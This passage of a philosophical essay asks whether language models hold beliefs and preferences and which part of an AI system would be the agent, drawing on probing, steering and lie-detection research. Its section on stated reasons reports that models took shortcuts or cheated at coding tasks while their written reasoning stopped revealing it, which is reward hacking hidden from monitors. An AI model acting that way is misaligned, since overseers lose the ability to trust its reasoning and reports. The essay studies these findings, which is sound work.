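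The reply shows that training for prediction could produce beliefs, but not that it has. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions that a pattern of activity inside a model must meet to represent something, and apply them to belief. The pattern must carry information about whether a statement is true, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to be wrong.

They explain the second condition with an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says. The forecasts come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. Similarly, the accurate information a researcher extracts from a model may not be what guides the model's behavior.

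In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a different argument, about language model agents, that covers desires as well as beliefs. They discuss a simulated town called Smallville, where each resident is a language model connected to a file of sentences about what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. One resident, whose file included the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and used their suggestions.

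On one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the resident had this disposition, and that it would be hard to explain all its conversations without mentioning the party. Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. On Eric Schwitzgebel's version of that view, a resident that felt nothing could be at most a borderline case of a believer.

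These agents are unusually easy to study in one way, because anyone can open the file and edit the sentences about the party. The surrounding program ensures that the relevant sentences reach the model. But a written goal influences behaviour only if the model uses it, so what controls the agent still depends on what happens inside the model.

### Experiments that change a model's internal states

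As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, usually a simple formula, to estimate something from the activations, such as how much the model favours a task. They can then "steer" the model by shifting the activations in the direction the probe identified and see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, and scored each task based on its choices. A probe of the model's activations, trained on 4,000 of the tasks, predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then took 150 pairs of tasks and shifted the activations for the two tasks in opposite directions. The probability that the model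 chose a given task went from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they shifted the activations. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

A calculator's stored number also controls its output, so control alone doesn't make an internal state a preference. But the state that Gilg and colleagues found resembles a preference in other ways. The probe did nearly as well on topics left out of its training. When the researchers told the model that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, closely matching the change in the model's choices. A functionalist should count this as good evidence that something like a preference guided the model's behavior.

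Steering can also change which source a model uses. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a Qwen model answered questions from one of two documents and used the second 51.5% of the time. Pushing its internal state one way raised this to 74.7%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Random pushes left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma model, where steering changed the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random push.

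Other experiments show that a state can be easy to read without having much control over what a model does. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes giving a model conflicting instructions, such as to write a bulleted list and a numbered one. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on steering success, compared with 0.530 for another direction, and steering with it made the model refuse requests and repeat itself.

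Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a case close to that of the planning van. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. A probe could reconstruct a blurry version of the map from the model's activations, with the model's position and the goal roughly in the right place. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% would have been correct on that map. We would expect this from a system that acts on its beliefs and is sometimes wrong, like Malcolm's dog barking up the wrong tree.

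But Arghal and colleagues couldn't change the model's behaviour by altering activations at a single layer. They succeeded only when they changed every layer at once, either where the model was reading the map or just before it moved. Changing every layer where the model reads the map is much like giving it a different map, so it doesn't show that the reconstructed map was guiding the model. Arghal and colleagues say that establishing the causal link remains an open challenge.

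Even when steering works, it only shows what a state can do when somebody alters it, and a large enough change might give the state an influence it doesn't normally have. This worry is less serious for the experiment on preferences, because the largest change was only 6% of the usual size of the activations at that layer. Together, the experiments show that some internal states of some models control some of their choices. Nobody has yet traced a long piece of work by a leading model back to its goals in this way.

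### Inconsistent answers

Critics also doubt that models have beliefs, since their answers can change when somebody rewords the question. If a woman believes her train leaves at six, that belief should guide her answer both when someone asks her the departure time and when someone asks if she has time for dinner first. A system that gives unrelated answers to the two questions doesn't seem to have a belief that controls both.

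This objection was stronger a few years ago. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models more often answer related questions consistently. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and tested whether it predicted the model's answers to new prompts. The predictions were useful for highly capable models, and they generally improved as models became more capable. People are inconsistent too, so occasional lapses don't show that a model has no beliefs.

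Reading beliefs directly from a model's activations has proved harder. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. One probe classified 83% of simple scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of their negations, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", when it had seen no negations in training. They concluded that the probes had probably learned to detect something that merely tended to accompany truth.

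Later methods have the same weakness in a milder form. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors. All four worked better on more capable models when the researchers had prompted the models to lie. But the detectors that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed. These failures leave open whether models have beliefs, but they make it risky to claim to know what a particular model believes.

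### Models that play roles

On another view, a language model has no beliefs or desires of its own and only plays characters who have them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues defended this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. The model outputs a statement that it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names one. If the player regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its answers. A person who switched objects would be cheating, but the model may never have settled on one.

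The example shows that a model can speak as if it had a belief it doesn't have, but not that models never commit to anything. A language model agent could write the object in its notes and consult them before each answer.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preferences they found belonged to one character or to several. They asked Gemma to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were slightly opposed to those of its usual helpful assistant. The direction they had found using the assistant controlled the choices of all six characters they steered, moving the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95% on average. When Gemma played the evil character, activity along this direction was higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. Increasing that activity could make the evil character more evil, but didn't measurably make the assistant more evil.

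The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms to represent what each character prefers. If a single agent with its own preferences were behind all the characters, probes trained on several characters might have detected those preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of them, although they tested only a limited set of characters.

The view that models role-play characters is compatible with internal states that control behaviour. Someone who pretends to be a courier to steal a parcel still takes the parcel. But the thief has his own purpose for pretending, and nobody has found a comparable purpose behind a model's characters. A functionalist can accept this and say that the preferences belong to whichever character the model is playing.

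### Stated reasons and real ones

The reasoning that language models write down doesn't always show why they act as they do, even though it seems to answer Anscombe's question "Why?" before anyone asks it. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that during one training run it had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but this didn't mean that it took fewer of them. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

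Training had penalised the model for writing about shortcuts, and it wrote about them less. It need not have been trying to hide anything, but the result makes written reasoning a less reliable guide to why a model did something. Anthropic's investigators relied mostly on such reasoning when they looked for hidden goals behind their models' break-ins, and Cooney's best lie detector relies on it too. Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar when they deliberately applied such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Their model kept cheating at programming tasks, but its reasoning often no longer revealed that it intended to.

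People also give poor explanations of their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In a later experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people didn't notice, and many explained their choice by describing features of the face they had rejected.

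Nobody concludes from this that shoppers never act for reasons, so a model's inaccurate explanations aren't enough to show that it has none. The comparison still supports the sceptic a little, because we have plenty of other evidence that people act for reasons. If a model's explanations are unreliable, those who believe it is an agent need other evidence too. Researchers can get some by steering the model. If they suspect that it chose a document for a certain reason, they can alter the internal state they think is responsible and see whether the choice changes, whatever the model writes about it.

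### Which part would be the agent

If some AI systems do act for reasons, it is not obvious what the agent would be. One candidate is the model (the trained network), but it seems more natural to think of the model as an ability that many agents could share. A single model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, helping one person write a complaint and another answer it. If it were one agent, it would be pursuing all these goals without any of them influencing the others.

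Another candidate is the character that the model presents. This fits the experiments on preferences, where the model's choices depended on which character it was playing. A character can also remain recognisable through a long conversation, but it can't send an email or remember last week's instructions unless something else gives it the means.

The third candidate is the whole system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of progress. Suppose such a system is booking a train for a woman with a morning appointment. She moves the appointment to the afternoon, the harness records the change in its notes, and the system books a later train. The notes can't book anything, and the model wouldn't have known about the change without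 them, so only the whole system adapts in the way that Kenton and colleagues require.

For long tasks, the whole system therefore seems the best candidate for being the agent. Hornsby and Mele similarly think the agent is the human being, not a state or part inside. But an AI system has less definite boundaries than a human. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common kind of learning program in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. A detailed diagram of the program contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser one contains a single agent.

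Engineers can also take a system apart in ways that nobody can with a person. They could replace the model that is booking the train with a newer one and leave the notes unchanged. The new model would probably continue the booking, though it might choose a different train. Someone who identifies the agent with its plans would say the same agent had continued, while someone who identifies it with the model would say another had taken over. The engineers could also copy the notes and start a second system with the same plan and the same record of the past. If the woman then told only one system that she had cancelled her trip, the other would keep looking for a train.
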